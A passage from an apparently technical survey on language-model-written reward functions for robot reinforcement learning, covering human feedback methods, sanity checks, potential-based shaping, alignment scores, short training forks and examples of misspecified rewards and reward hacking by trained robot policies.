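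Most students preferred the gait developed with human comments, which took five reward programs, while the automatic search could test up to 400. Every student judged the same two policies, so the study is good evidence that one gait looked better than the other but weak evidence of how often comments would produce such an improvement. The researchers also seem to have written the comments themselves, although they deliberately kept the wording colloquial.

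### Choosing between rollouts

People can sometimes recognise the behaviour they want without being able to describe it. *ICPL* (in-context preference learning; Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses people's choices instead of their comments. In each round, a language model writes six programs, and a person picks the best and worst of the six resulting videos. Finding the best takes five pairwise comparisons, and finding the worst of the remaining five takes four, so five rounds take 45. Picking the overall winner takes four more, for a total of 49.

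The choice shows the model which programs worked best and worst, but not why, and there are only 30 possible answers per round. ICPL therefore also gives the model the values of each reward component during training, the records of earlier winners, and another model's description of how each winner differed from the one before.

On the Isaac Gym tasks, ICPL did at least as well as methods that train a neural network on preferences, with over 30 times fewer comparisons. This test used the benchmark's own score, not people, to pick the best and worst programs, so the choices were always consistent. ICPL also had an advantage because its model received the task description, while the other methods had to learn the reward from the comparisons alone. On the two easiest tasks, it wrote correct programs before getting any feedback. ICPL has to train 30 policies to collect its 49 comparisons, so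 it saves human effort but not necessarily computation.

Yu, Tan and colleagues then repeated the tasks with human participants and reported that the method still worked, although people's choices were much noisier. They also used human feedback to train a humanoid to jump like a person, a goal with no obvious formula. The final policy bent both legs and jumped stably.

*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) used far more human judgements. It objects that Eureka's need for a success measure is circular, because a designer who could write a good measure could write a good reward just as easily. This objection is too strong for stacking cubes, where success is easy to test but the test alone is hard to learn from. It is more convincing for driving, which was one of the paper's three tasks, along with humanoid running and opening a door with a robot hand.

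REvolve trained policies on 16 programs per generation for seven generations. In each generation, ten evaluators each compared 20 pairs of clips and ticked boxes for what they liked and what needed improvement. The Elo system used in chess turned these 200 judgements into a score for each program. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote new programs by modifying one component of an existing program or combining components from two. Programs with higher scores were more likely to be chosen for this, and the prompt included the feedback evaluators had ticked for them.

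For the final comparison, a new group of evaluators judged the best policy from each method, with every rating starting at 1500:

| Source of the policy | Driving | Humanoid running | Opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | | |
| REvolve, human feedback | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve, automatic feedback | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka, human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka, automatic feedback | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
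| Expert-written reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

Human feedback improved both methods on all three tasks. It also improved their scores on hand-coded success measures, even though the automatic versions used those measures to select programs, so the evaluators seem to have provided useful information that the automatic record lacked.

The differences between REvolve and Eureka are smaller than the rankings suggest. On the standard Elo scale, the 76-point gap in driving means people would prefer REvolve's policy about 61% of the time, and the 29-point gap in running means about 54%. Hazra and colleagues used only two random seeds, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

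Each clip lasts 30 to 40 seconds. An evaluator needs about 23 minutes to watch them one after another, which adds up to about 27 hours of viewing over seven generations. Training one generation of driving policies took much longer, about 50 hours on 16 A100 graphics processors, so a full search would last about two weeks and need evaluators throughout.

### Comments from users of a feeding robot

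In the studies of written comments so far, the researchers themselves seem to have given the feedback. For *PrefCLM*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead recruited ten university staff and students (average age 24.5) to try a robot arm that brings a spoon to the mouth of a seated person. Each participant first described what they wanted from the robot, then commented on its behaviour three times, with about two hours of training before each comment.

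PrefCLM uses generated code to train a reward model, rather than as the reward itself. Ten copies of a language model each write a function that scores a whole stretch of behaviour, and the functions' combined scores determine which of two stretches is better. The reward model is trained on these comparisons. If a participant says that the spoon's path is too direct, one copy may put more weight on smoothness while another adds a term for curvature. The system then uses the revised functions to judge the stored behaviour again and retrains the reward model.

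When PrefCLM combines the functions' scores, it gives more influence to functions that clearly favor one rollout. Suppose two functions each divide their scores 45 to 55 between rollouts A and B, while a third divides its scores 90 to 10. A majority vote would choose B. PrefCLM assigns each function a degree of belief in A, a degree of belief in B and a degree of indecision, which is larger when the scores are close. It then combines these using Dempster–Shafer theory. With the settings from the simulated tests, the result is 82% belief in A. This weighting makes sense if a wide gap reflects a real difference between the rollouts, but a function with a badly scaled score would gain the same influence.

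After training, each participant tried three policies three times in random order, without knowing which was which. One was the policy before personalisation, and the other two had been personalised using the participant's comments, one by PrefCLM and one by an adapted version of Eureka. Participants were significantly more satisfied with PrefCLM's policy than with either alternative, and rated it as more personalised than the adapted Eureka's.

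This is stronger evidence about users than the studies in which researchers wrote the comments. But ten young adults at a university may not want the same things as people who can't feed themselves. The original policy had also received less training, so some of the improvement over it may have come from the additional training. The comparison with Eureka is fairer in this respect, but it is between two complete systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of using ten functions.

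### Demonstrations and direct edits

A demonstration can include details that a person wouldn't think to mention. For example, someone demonstrating cube stacking could steer the arm through the whole task, including the release. But one demonstration doesn't show which details matter. If the arm makes a wide curve around the green cube, the curve could be a requirement or just the way that person moved.

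Demonstrations also take more effort than comments. Ma and colleagues point out that methods that infer rewards from demonstrations need expensive data from experts. None of Text2Reward, Eureka, ICPL and REvolve uses demonstrations to rewrite code. Hazra and colleagues did record an expert driving in the simulator, but only to set an upper limit for their scores.

Editing the code is the most precise form of feedback and requires the most expertise. A person can change one line of a generated program, or write a first version for the model to improve. Either way, someone should check what the model does next. In one of Ma and colleagues' tasks, two robot hands pass an object from one palm to the other. The expert's reward was equivalent to

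exp(−10 × distance − 0.2 × rotation error).

The training record showed that the rotation error wasn't falling. GPT-4's explanation was that it would make the reward more sensitive to rotation, but its new reward was equivalent to

exp(−12.5 × distance − 0.1 × rotation error),

which gives rotation half as much weight as before. The search still raised the success rate from 33% to 64%, so the mistake did no lasting harm. But as with Eureka's penalty for fast spinning, the code did the opposite of what the explanation described.

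### What feedback can miss

People can only comment on behaviour they see. If a fault occurs in 2% of rollouts, a person who watches five of them has about a 10% chance of seeing it. The recorded rollouts may also leave out whole situations. If every video of the cube task starts with the cubes far apart, nobody will see what the arm does when the cubes start out touching.

Hazra and colleagues' driving experiments may be an example. They trained new policies in heavier traffic using the best REvolve reward, which people had chosen by watching the standard simulator. These policies lasted an average of 135 steps out of 1,000, while a human driver completed all 1,000. The researchers suspect that the policy's vision system failed to detect oncoming cars, so the low average isn't clear evidence of a fault in the reward. Policies trained with the expert-written reward averaged only 71 steps.

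Other faults cannot be seen even when the video shows the behaviour. For example, an arm may grip the cube much too hard without looking any different. Wang and colleagues raise a similar concern about using vision-language models as judges, because images of the state do not include the robot's actions and may hide qualities such as smoothness.

Faults in the code can also remain after feedback if the behaviour looks good enough. In Text2Reward's final cube program, a bonus of 3 for releasing the cube is in a block that runs only while the gripper is holding the cube, so the arm can never earn it. Another line rewards an empty gripper for moving to the spot above the second cube.

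The final humanoid program has similar problems. As printed, the penalty for lifted feet adds up a count over all the simulated robots and subtracts the same total from each robot's reward, so it depends very little on what any single robot did. The reward for "alternating" legs is the difference between two joint positions, which a robot can earn without alternating its legs. Both terms remained after every round of comments, and the second may have encouraged the hopping in round 3.

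A rewrite can also address one complaint but undo the fix for an earlier one. In round 4, GPT-4 responded to the complaint about hopping and removed the penalty it had added to stop the duck walk. The person's comment refers to the reward function, so they must have noticed the change in the code. A user who saw only videos would not have known about it until the duck walk returned.

In its apology, GPT-4 mentions the "duck walk", a phrase that doesn't appear in the round 4 program or the comment on it, so the earlier conversation was probably still in the prompt. If so, keeping old comments there did not prevent the mistake. GPT-4 also restored only what the person had asked for. It never restored the separate reward for height, which it had removed in the same rewrite.

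## Checking a program before committing to it

Automatic search and human feedback both evaluate a reward program by the policy it produces, so each evaluation requires a training run. A designer can find many faults before a full training run. The fastest checks run the code on a few invented states and take seconds. Others add up the reward for behaviour that no policy has yet been trained to produce, or compare the program's totals with people's rankings. The slowest checks are short training runs.

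### Running the code on invented states

Perez and colleagues ran each generated function on placeholder inputs before training and, as in Text2Reward, sent error messages back to the model so it could correct the function. A typical error was a calculation that mixed data stored on the processor with data stored on the graphics card. Cardenoso and Caarls also checked the type and shape of the output, which should be one number for each simulated robot.

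Code that passes these tests can still be useless. When Perez and colleagues tried StarCoder, an open model from 2023, on 32 functions that set goal positions, only four ran after correction, and only one of those gave a valid position. Cardenoso and Caarls's results are more relevant because they concern rewards. They ran their whole search ten times on each of five tasks, and each run's final program had passed the tests and beaten its rivals. On new random seeds, the final programs did worse on average than the simulator's hand-written reward on all five tasks. The four-legged robot Ant averaged a speed of 5.30, compared with 7.04 with the hand-written reward, and the robot arm had the drawer open in 15% of steps, compared with 36%.

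Tests of what the reward means are more useful, and Perez and colleagues had the language model write those too. They prompted it to check only whether a reward should be positive or negative, which is sensible because the exact values are arbitrary. But the example they print checks for exact values, 0 when the cube is at its target and 0.15 when it is 10 centimetres above, so a correct program would fail. The example also places the cubes 15 to 25 centimetres above the floor, although the tabletop is 78 centimetres high. A model that misunderstands the task can make the same mistake in both the program and its tests, so a person should read the tests, which are usually shorter than the program.

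A person can also write tests that need no exact values. Three simple ones would have exposed faults in generated programs from earlier sections:

| Test | Fault it would have exposed |
|---|---|
| Raise one input and check that the reward moves the right way | Eureka's penalty for fast spinning, which shrank as the speed rose |
| Check that at least one realistic state reaches every line | Text2Reward's bonus for letting go of the cube, in a block that ran only while the gripper held it |
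| Change one simulated robot and check that the other robots' rewards stay the same | The humanoid's penalty for lifted feet, which added up a count over all the robots |

The cube program passes all three, and its reward stays between 0 and 0.9 at every step before the end. But comparing two states suggests a possible problem. When the red cube is in place on the green one, the reward is 0.9 while the gripper holds the red cube and at most 0.6 just after release. That drop might not matter, because a reward of 10 follows ten steps later. The designer has to look at whole rollouts to find out whether 10 is enough to offset the drop.

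### Eight sanity checks from autonomous driving

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) proposed eight checks that need only the reward function and some thought about the task. They applied the checks to 19 published papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of these in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers. For each check, the table gives their findings, or their example where they did not count failures, and shows how the check applies to the cube program.

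| Fault to look for | In the driving papers | In the cube program |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping with no guarantee that it is safe | 13 of 19 papers shaped the reward | All three partial rewards are shaping of this kind |
| A ranking that people would reject | 7 of 9 rewards gave a crash a higher total than staying parked | Holding the cube forever may beat letting go |
| Too much or too little tolerance of risk | None of 9 required safer driving than a drunk teenager's | Toppling the stack costs only time |
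| Loopholes that a policy can learn | No catastrophic ones; one car always tried to stay in the centre of the track | Holding the cube, again |
| Missing outcomes | Example: passenger comfort | Whether the green cube moves |
| Outcomes counted twice | Example: separate penalties for collisions and repair costs | Two terms pay for having the gripper at the cube |
| Tuning the reward until the agent does well | All 8 papers whose researchers described their process | Depends on what the designer does next |
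| An incomplete description of the problem | 9 of 10 papers | No time limit |

Failing any of the first four checks identifies a fault. The last four only give warnings.

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared two imaginary cars, one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one that stays parked. Nearly anyone would prefer the parked car. Seven of the nine reward functions for which they could estimate both total rewards gave the crashed car the higher total, because it had collected so much reward for progress before the crash.

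The third check measures how much risk a reward function accepts. If p is the share of trips that end in success and the rest end in a crash, the break-even point is where

total for staying parked = p · (total for success) + (1 − p) · (total for a crash).

Suppose a successful 10-kilometre trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash halfway earns −90. Driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when p, the probability of finishing the trip, is 0.9, so the reward favours driving even if almost one trip in ten ends in a crash. At that break-even point, the car drives 95 kilometres per crash (nine full trips and one half trip). To require 100,000 kilometres per crash, the designer would have to set the total for a crash at about −100,000. A penalty of −90 looks severe next to a reward of 10, which may be why people miss such errors when they read the code. The most cautious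 reward function that Knox and colleagues examined would still have favoured driving a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17.

One objection is that a huge penalty can teach a learner that drives badly never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as driving improves. Their totals also leave out discounting. Nearly all the papers discounted future rewards during training, so their agents may have faced different trade-offs. One of the rewards was for a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply. Even so, a reward function that scores certain collision higher than staying parked is seriously flawed, whatever the exact accident rates.

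Despite the seventh check, Knox and colleagues accept reward tuning when the designer keeps the real goal separate and adjusts only the shaping. Eureka's whole approach relies on such tuning, and its success measure provides that separation. But Knox and colleagues also worry that a reward tuned with one learning algorithm, environment and length of training may do worse when any of these changes, and that concern still applies to Eureka. In Cardenoso and Caarls's cabinet task, the best program from their main method kept the drawer open in 82% of steps with the random seed used in the search, but in only 52% with four new seeds.

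These checks depend on someone thinking of the right rollouts. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which also covers driving, finds no other comprehensive method for validating reward functions. It also argues that a person can't check by hand whether a reward encourages unwanted behaviour in a domain as complex as traffic. Checking by hand is much more practical with two cubes and one arm.

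### Adding up the reward for a loop

To test for a loophole, Knox and colleagues suggest taking a rollout that contains the unwanted behaviour, changing as little as possible to remove it, and comparing the total rewards of the two versions. If the original rollout has the higher total, the reward probably has a loophole.

Suppose the arm has just placed the red cube on the green one and still has hold of it. If it keeps holding, the program pays 0.3 for the gripper's closeness to the cube, 0.3 for the grip and 0.3 for the cube's position, or 0.9 at every step. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, this is worth

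0.9 + 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.99² + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.99) = 90.

Letting go earns the final reward of 10 and ends the episode. Holding the cube forever is worth nine times as much as finishing the task, so a learner that maximises this reward will never let go.

The figure of 10 slightly understates the value of letting go. The program gives the final reward only after the cube has rested for ten steps, but it can give up to 0.6 per step during the first nine. With these rewards included and the final reward discounted, letting go is worth about 14. A time limit also lowers the value of holding, to about 78 if 200 steps remain. But holding is still worth more whenever at least 18 steps remain, which covers nearly any realistic episode.

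Raising the final reward above about 93 would make letting go the better choice, but this threshold depends on the discount factor γ. If someone later raised γ to 0.999 to make the agent more patient, holding would be worth 900 and the agent would again prefer to hold on.

The same sum works for behaviour that repeats over several steps. If a loop takes n steps and earns a discounted total of C each time round, repeating it forever is worth C / (1 − γⁿ). The designer can compare this with the value of finishing from the same state. With free-form code, unlike a reward machine, the designer has to guess which behaviour might repeat. The best places to look are usually the states with the highest reward before the end.

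A program can pass this test and still fail in training. Text2Reward's first stacking program gave more reward for letting go than for holding on, yet the trained arm never let go. Adding up the rewards shows what the best policy would do, but a learner may settle on a worse policy before it discovers the best one.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

The fault in the cube program is that it rewards a good position again at every step. Potential-based shaping, which Zhang and colleagues used to reward progress on long tasks, avoids this. For each move from state s to state s′, it adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the task reward r, where the potential Φ assigns a number to each state. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this leaves the best policies unchanged for any Φ.

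The reason is that the added terms cancel over a rollout. If the states are s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted sum of the shaping is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and the total depends only on the starting state. The shaping therefore changes the return of every policy from that state by the same amount and can't make a worse policy score higher than a better one.

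For the cubes, the task reward r is 10 for a finished stack and 0 otherwise. The potential can be the sum of the three old partial rewards, which is 0.9 while the gripper holds the red cube in place, and must be 0 once the episode has ended. The two choices now have these values, again treating the final reward as immediate:

| Choice | Shaped reward | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hold forever | 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.009 per step | −0.009 / 0.01 = −0.9 |
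| Let go and finish | 10 + 0.99 × 0 − 0.9 | 9.1 |

The difference is 10, exactly as it would be with no shaping at all. The revised program needs the variables from the previous step as well as the current ones:

```python
def potential(gripper, red, green, held):
    target = green + np.array([0, 0, 0.04])
    reach = 0.3 * np.exp(-10 * np.linalg.norm(gripper - red))
    hold  = 0.3 if held else 0.0
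    place = 0.3 * np.exp(-10 * np.linalg.norm(red - target))
    return reach + hold + place

def reward(before, now, steps_at_rest):
    if steps_at_rest >= 10:
        return 10.0 - potential(*before), True
    return 0.99 * potential(*now) - potential(*before), False
```

This version still has a practical weakness. When the gripper opens, the potential drops from 0.9 to 0.6, so the arm receives about −0.31 at that step and recovers it only with the final reward. The theorem guarantees that letting go is part of the best policy, but not how quickly a learner will discover this. A better potential would keep the 0.3 for holding even after the gripper opens, provided the cube is at its target, so that letting go brings almost no penalty. The designer can try such changes freely because none of them alters which policy is best.

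The guarantee holds only if the number 0.99 in the code matches the discount factor used in training and the potential is zero at the end of an episode. If the final potential isn't zero, the last term doesn't cancel, and the agent gains by ending the episode in a state with a high potential. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proved a stronger guarantee for tasks without a time limit, which is that potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of all behaviours, including the bad ones, as long as they have the same distribution of starting states. If one rollout starts with the cube already in the gripper and another starts with the gripper far away, the shaping subtracts more from the first, so their shaped totals aren't comparable.

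The theorem also means that shaping cannot correct mistakes in the task reward. For example, no choice of Φ would help if the program gave a reward of 10 for a cube in the right place without checking that the gripper had let go. Knox and colleagues recommend defining the task reward and the shaping separately and reporting both totals, which makes such mistakes easier to see. None of the eight papers with shaped rewards that they studied in detail described this separation.

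### Comparing totals with human rankings

The checks so far rely on the designer to recognise bad behaviour from a description. A person who knows the task can also watch pairs of recorded rollouts and say which is better. The designer then runs the reward program on the same recordings and counts how often the rollout that the person preferred gets the higher total reward.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues turned this count into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

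(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P counts the pairs on which the person and the program agree, and Q counts those on which they disagree. X₀ counts pairs tied only in the program's ranking, and Y₀ counts pairs tied only in the person's. The score ranges from −1, when every ranking is reversed, to 1, when they agree completely. If a program agrees with the person on 8 of 10 pairs and there are no ties, the score is (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6.

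A designer who already has varied recordings can compute the score without new training or a correct reward function to compare with. The score stays the same if the designer multiplies every reward by a positive number or adds potential-based shaping under the conditions above, as it should, because these changes don't affect which behaviour is best.

Programs with similar scores can fail in different ways. Suppose a sparse reward gives both rollouts zero in 6 of the 10 pairs and ranks the other 4 correctly. Its score is 4 / √(10 × 4) ≈ 0.63, close to the score of the program with two wrong rankings. The sparse reward never reverses the person's ranking but is hard to learn from, while the other program may lead the agent towards the wrong behaviour. The designer should therefore look at P, Q and the ties as well as the score.

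The score also counts all pairs equally. Suppose a person ranks four 200-step recordings of the cube task from best to worst: the arm stacks the cube and lets go, holds it in place until time runs out, hovers beside it, or never comes near it. The original cube program reverses only the first two, so it agrees with the person on five of six pairs and scores 0.67, even though the pair it gets wrong reflects the fault that prevents the arm from ever finishing. If the recordings included no arm that holds on, the program would score 1. The recordings should therefore include rollouts that the program scores highly, and the designer should look at every disagreement involving them.

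Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues tested the score with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, who had to choose between finished reward functions for a small simulated world called Hungry-Thirsty. With access to the score, they chose a reward function that trained a good policy 41% more often, and their reported mental workload fell by a factor of 1.5. Most of them (82%) preferred having the score.

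Designing a reward function is harder than choosing between two finished ones, so Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. One of the researchers had already picked the better landing in each of 148 pairs of clips, and the participants saw 15 of these pairs. Everyone saw the total reward their weights gave to each clip, but only six also saw the alignment score. The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final weights and measured how often the lander touched down on its pad.

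The average success rate was 63% with the score and 20% without it. The researchers report this difference as significant, but the groups were tiny. The control group had five people, and its average of 20% with a standard error of 20 percentage points is possible only if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. If one more person's reward had also worked, the group's average would have doubled. The study is still encouraging because the control group could have counted the disagreements by hand, so apparently a single number that updates after every change helps people use information they already have.

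Participants still had to adjust the weights many times, an average of 44 with the score and 50 without it. The 2026 study therefore also trains reward models to maximise a smooth version of the score directly. A designer who trusts the terms in a reward program but not their weights could fit the weights to human rankings in the same way, although this can't add a missing term.

### Measuring the distance to a trusted reward

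Other methods, such as EPIC (Gleave et al., 2021) and STARC (Skalse et al., 2024), measure how far apart two reward functions are without training a policy on either. Subtracting one reward from the other wouldn't work, because rewards with the same best policy can differ at every step, as the shaped cube program and its plain task reward do. EPIC handles this by giving the same distance whether or not one of the rewards includes potential-based shaping.

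A distance measure compares two reward functions, so it can show whether a new program is correct only if the other function is already known to be correct. Muslimani and colleagues set aside both methods for this reason. Someone writing the first reward for a task has no such reference. A sparse success test might serve as one, but any gap in the test then goes unnoticed, as gaps in Eureka's success measure do.

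These distances are more useful once a trusted program exists. For example, an engineer might ask a language model to simplify or speed up a reward that has already trained good policies, then want to check whether its meaning has changed. The alignment score can also check this if the old program's totals replace the human rankings. It then measures how often the two versions rank a pair of rollouts the same way, and a person can watch recordings of any pair they rank differently.

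### Short training runs from a shared checkpoint

None of these checks shows whether an agent can learn from the reward. The only way to find out is to train on it, but the training can be short. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares a few candidate rewards by saving a partly trained policy and making one copy per candidate. It trains each copy briefly on its own reward, in a short run called a fork, and scores all the copies with the same success measure. Because the copies start out identical, a lucky start can't favour one candidate.

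The main difficulty is choosing when to make the copies, because a weak policy may never reach the states in which two rewards differ. If the arm can't yet grip a cube, for instance, a short run can't show which program handles the release better. Wu and colleagues tested this with three hand-built rewards for a simulated arm that opens a cabinet. They counted a comparison as reliable if the same candidate won at least 75% of repeated forks and its lead was clearly above a small threshold. In the table, A, B and C are the three candidates, and an asterisk marks a reliable winner.

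| Training before the fork | 50 updates | 100 updates | 200 updates | 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | A | A | A | A |
| 1,000 | B | C | C* | C* |
| 1,500 | B* | B* | C | C* |
| 2,000 | B | B | C | C |

At the first checkpoint, no fork gave a reliable answer, and the candidate that won most often there never won again. This supports the main claim that early rankings are misleading. The later results fit less well with the claim that rankings become informative once the policy is good enough. At 1,500, the two shortest forks reliably chose B and the longest reliably chose C, so the answer depended on how long the designer was willing to wait. At 2,000, no comparison met the standard.

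If the best reward changes during training, a designer can use one reward to get the policy started and then switch. Wu and colleagues tested this on the same task with a short warm-up on a dense reward, followed by a reward closer to the real goal. Over eight random seeds, they recorded the highest success score during training and the score at the end:

| Training schedule | Peak | Final |
|---|---|---|
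| Later reward from the start | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| Later reward from the start, with extra training equal to the cost of the forks | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| Warm-up of 50, then the later reward | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Warm-up of 100, then the later reward | 0.233 | 0.089 |

The gain in peak score is weak evidence that the warm-up helps. The warm-up raised the peak on five seeds and lowered it on three, and a paired test gave p = 0.305, so a difference this large could easily be due to chance. Extra training without a warm-up closed about 70% of the gap. The final scores are stronger evidence, because the extra training did nothing to stop the policy from losing its skill. Even with the warm-up, the policy ended well below its peak.

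The experiment also provides less evidence about forks than it seems to. The best schedule apparently switched rewards at 50, long before the first checkpoint in the table, so the reliable comparisons at 1,000 and later can't have determined when to switch. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues chose a schedule on three seeds and evaluated it on others. With the hand-built rewards, they chose the short warm-up, which reached a peak of 0.394 on the new seeds.

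The warm-up had mixed results with rewards written by a language model. It raised the average peak from 0.211 to 0.639 in a lightly filtered pool of candidates, but only from 0.145 to 0.207 in a more carefully curated pool. In the curated pool, training without a warm-up did best on the seeds used to choose a schedule. Wu and colleagues conclude that no fixed schedule suits every set of candidates. With the hand-built rewards, methods that kept choosing a reward during training from the latest evidence did worse still, reaching peaks between 0.05 and 0.11.

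Forking takes longer with more checkpoints, more candidates or longer runs. On the cabinet task, comparing three candidates took about 29 minutes and comparing ten took about 98. With ten candidates, the method ranked the best one first only half the time, but always ranked it in the top three. Forking is therefore better for narrowing a large batch to a shortlist than for picking the single best candidate.

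Wu and colleagues also tried a cube-stacking task in the same simulator. Every schedule failed, with peak success below 0.3%, and comparing policies that all score zero can't rank their rewards. For the two cubes, a designer could instead start the copies from a policy that already grips and carries the red cube, or score them by an earlier milestone, such as the share of rollouts in which the cube reaches its target. Scoring by a milestone has the same problem as rewarding partial progress, so the designer should use it only to choose which candidates to train further.

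### Choosing checks for a small or large budget

A designer with little computing time should test the code on a few dozen invented states, then write out four or five rollouts by hand. These should include a complete success, an agent that does nothing, and an agent that stays in the non-terminal state with the highest reward. Adding up the reward for each rollout takes a few lines of code and would have exposed the fault in the cube program before any training. If the program rewards partial progress, rewriting those rewards as potential-based shaping eliminates this kind of fault. If recordings from earlier policies exist, someone who knows the task can then rank a dozen pairs of them.

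If there is enough computing time to train many candidates, the same tests can run automatically on every program before it enters the search. More human rankings are worth collecting in this case, because one set of labelled recordings can be used to score any number of programs. Forks can then narrow the remaining candidates to two or three, preferably using several fork lengths, because the cabinet results changed with fork length. The finalists need full training on random seeds not used in the search.

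An automatic search should reject programs that crash or return the wrong type, but it should be more cautious about rejecting those that fail the other tests. Eureka's faulty reward for turning an object still trained a better policy than the expert's reward, and a strict filter would have rejected it. Sending the failed test back to the language model along with the training record would have kept the program in the search and given the model a chance to correct it.

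## Recognising and correcting a misspecified objective

A reward program can pass every check before training and still be misspecified, meaning that maximising its reward doesn't give the designer what they wanted. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy earns the reward through behaviour that defeats the reward's purpose.

Suppose the cube arm stacks correctly but shoves the green cube across the table on the way. The designer can put this rollout next to a clean one and ask four questions:

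1. Does the goal statement forbid the shove? If not, the statement omitted a requirement.
2. Do the two rollouts differ in any variable that the program reads? If not, the variables can't express the requirement.
3. Does the program give the clean rollout a higher total? If not, the translation into code changed the meaning.
4. Does the success measure give the clean rollout a higher score? If not, a search that selects by this measure may keep returning programs whose policies shove.

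Few published studies trace the failure of a language model's reward to one of these causes, and some of those do so only in part.

### A requirement missing from the goal statement

A designer who works only in simulation may never think to specify that a robot shouldn't strain its motors. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a policy trained in simulation is moved to a real robot. They first asked Eureka for a reward that would make a small four-legged robot run forward at exactly 2 metres per second. In simulation, a policy can often score higher by overworking the motors or moving unnaturally, so Eureka's search tends to favour programs without safety terms. On a real five-metre track, the resulting policy didn't move the robot forward.

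They then added a safety instruction. It told GPT-4 that the policy would run on a real robot and should be steady, with the torso level and about 0.34 metres high, and with smooth leg movements that stay within the joints' limits. GPT-4's final program multiplies five components, each between 0 and 1:

reward = speed × height × orientation × joint limits × smoothness

Because the components are multiplied, good speed can't make up for bad posture. If the robot runs at exactly the right speed but its torso is 10 centimetres too low, the height component is exp(−5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.61, and the robot loses 39% of the whole reward. If any joint exceeds its limits, the reward is zero.

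DrEureka also uses domain randomisation, which means training the policy in many versions of the simulator with different friction, mass and other physical properties. The results on the real track show how much each change contributed:

| Reward and training | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| No safety instruction, no randomisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Safety instruction, no randomisation | 1.21 | 4.17 |
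| Safety instruction and randomisation, average of 16 configurations | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| Safety instruction and randomisation, best configuration | 1.83 | 5.00 |
| Reward and randomisation designed by people | 1.32 | 4.17 |

The first two rows differ only in the reward, so the safety instruction seems to account for most of the improvement. But each row apparently comes from a single reward search, and another search without the instruction might have found a program that worked.

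The instruction was also much more specific than "be safe", so somebody had to know the right torso height and think of joint limits. For a later task, in which the robot balanced on a yoga ball, the prompt included an instruction to multiply any torque penalty by about 0.00001. The success measure for running still covered only speed, so the search would have selected a candidate reward program that didn't follow the safety instruction but produced slightly faster running.

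### A meaning changed in translation

DrEureka's reward for a robot hand that turns a cube contains a clearer translation error. For safety, the instruction specified a rotation speed of about 0.25 radians per second but allowed faster rotation. Ma and colleagues explain that they limited the encouraged speed because the simulator sometimes mismeasured extreme speeds, and that the policy is not explicitly rewarded for going faster.

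GPT-4's final program does reward it for going faster. Above the target, the component for a speed v is

0.25 + 1 − exp(0.25 − v).

This equals 0.25 at the target speed, about 0.78 at 1 radian per second, and approaches 1.25 as the speed rises. The program therefore rewards extra speed that was only meant to be allowed. It also defines a coefficient for an angular velocity penalty but never uses it. The mistake did little visible harm on the real hand, where the best policy turned the cube by 9.39 radians in 20 seconds, or about 0.47 radians per second, without dropping it. Eureka's faulty penalty for fast spinning is a similar error.

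### Variables that cannot express the goal

A reward can also fail because a variable it uses is unreliable. In the hand example, high values of the simulator's rotation-speed variable don't reliably reflect how fast the cube turns, so no formula based on that variable alone could correctly reward very fast rotation.

A program that scores videos also can't assess anything a camera can't record. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) uses 21 simulated tasks to compare six published systems in which a language model writes and revises rewards. One of them, RDA, selects rewards by asking a vision-language model to rate images of the trained policy. It performed less consistently on tasks such as helping a patient, perhaps because success depends on quantities like contact force, which images don't show.

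Neither case shows that the missing variable alone caused a failure. A clean example would be a program that fails, then works once somebody adds the variable and changes nothing else. Published examples seem to be very rare for rewards written by language models.

### A success measure that rewards the wrong policy

The same comparison gives stronger evidence that success measures can be faulty. In two of its tasks, a simulated humanoid has to walk or crawl, and researchers judge the result by a reward that the benchmark supplies. Of 67 policies trained on generated rewards, nine earned more than 75% of the available benchmark reward. Two of the researchers watched videos of all nine and judged every one unnatural, with the robots flailing their limbs frantically.

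Reinforcement learning sometimes finds strange solutions, so the researchers checked whether the learning algorithm was the cause. They wrote two policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both earned about as much benchmark reward as the trained policies, which shows that the problem is in the benchmark reward itself. A search that selects by this reward does not favour a normal walk over these behaviours.

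The two raters also co-wrote the study, but few people would describe rocking in place as walking. Someone could find the mistake in Eureka's door tasks by comparing the description with the code. The humanoid measure looks reasonable, so its flaw becomes apparent only when someone watches a policy that satisfies it.

### When a reward can be hacked

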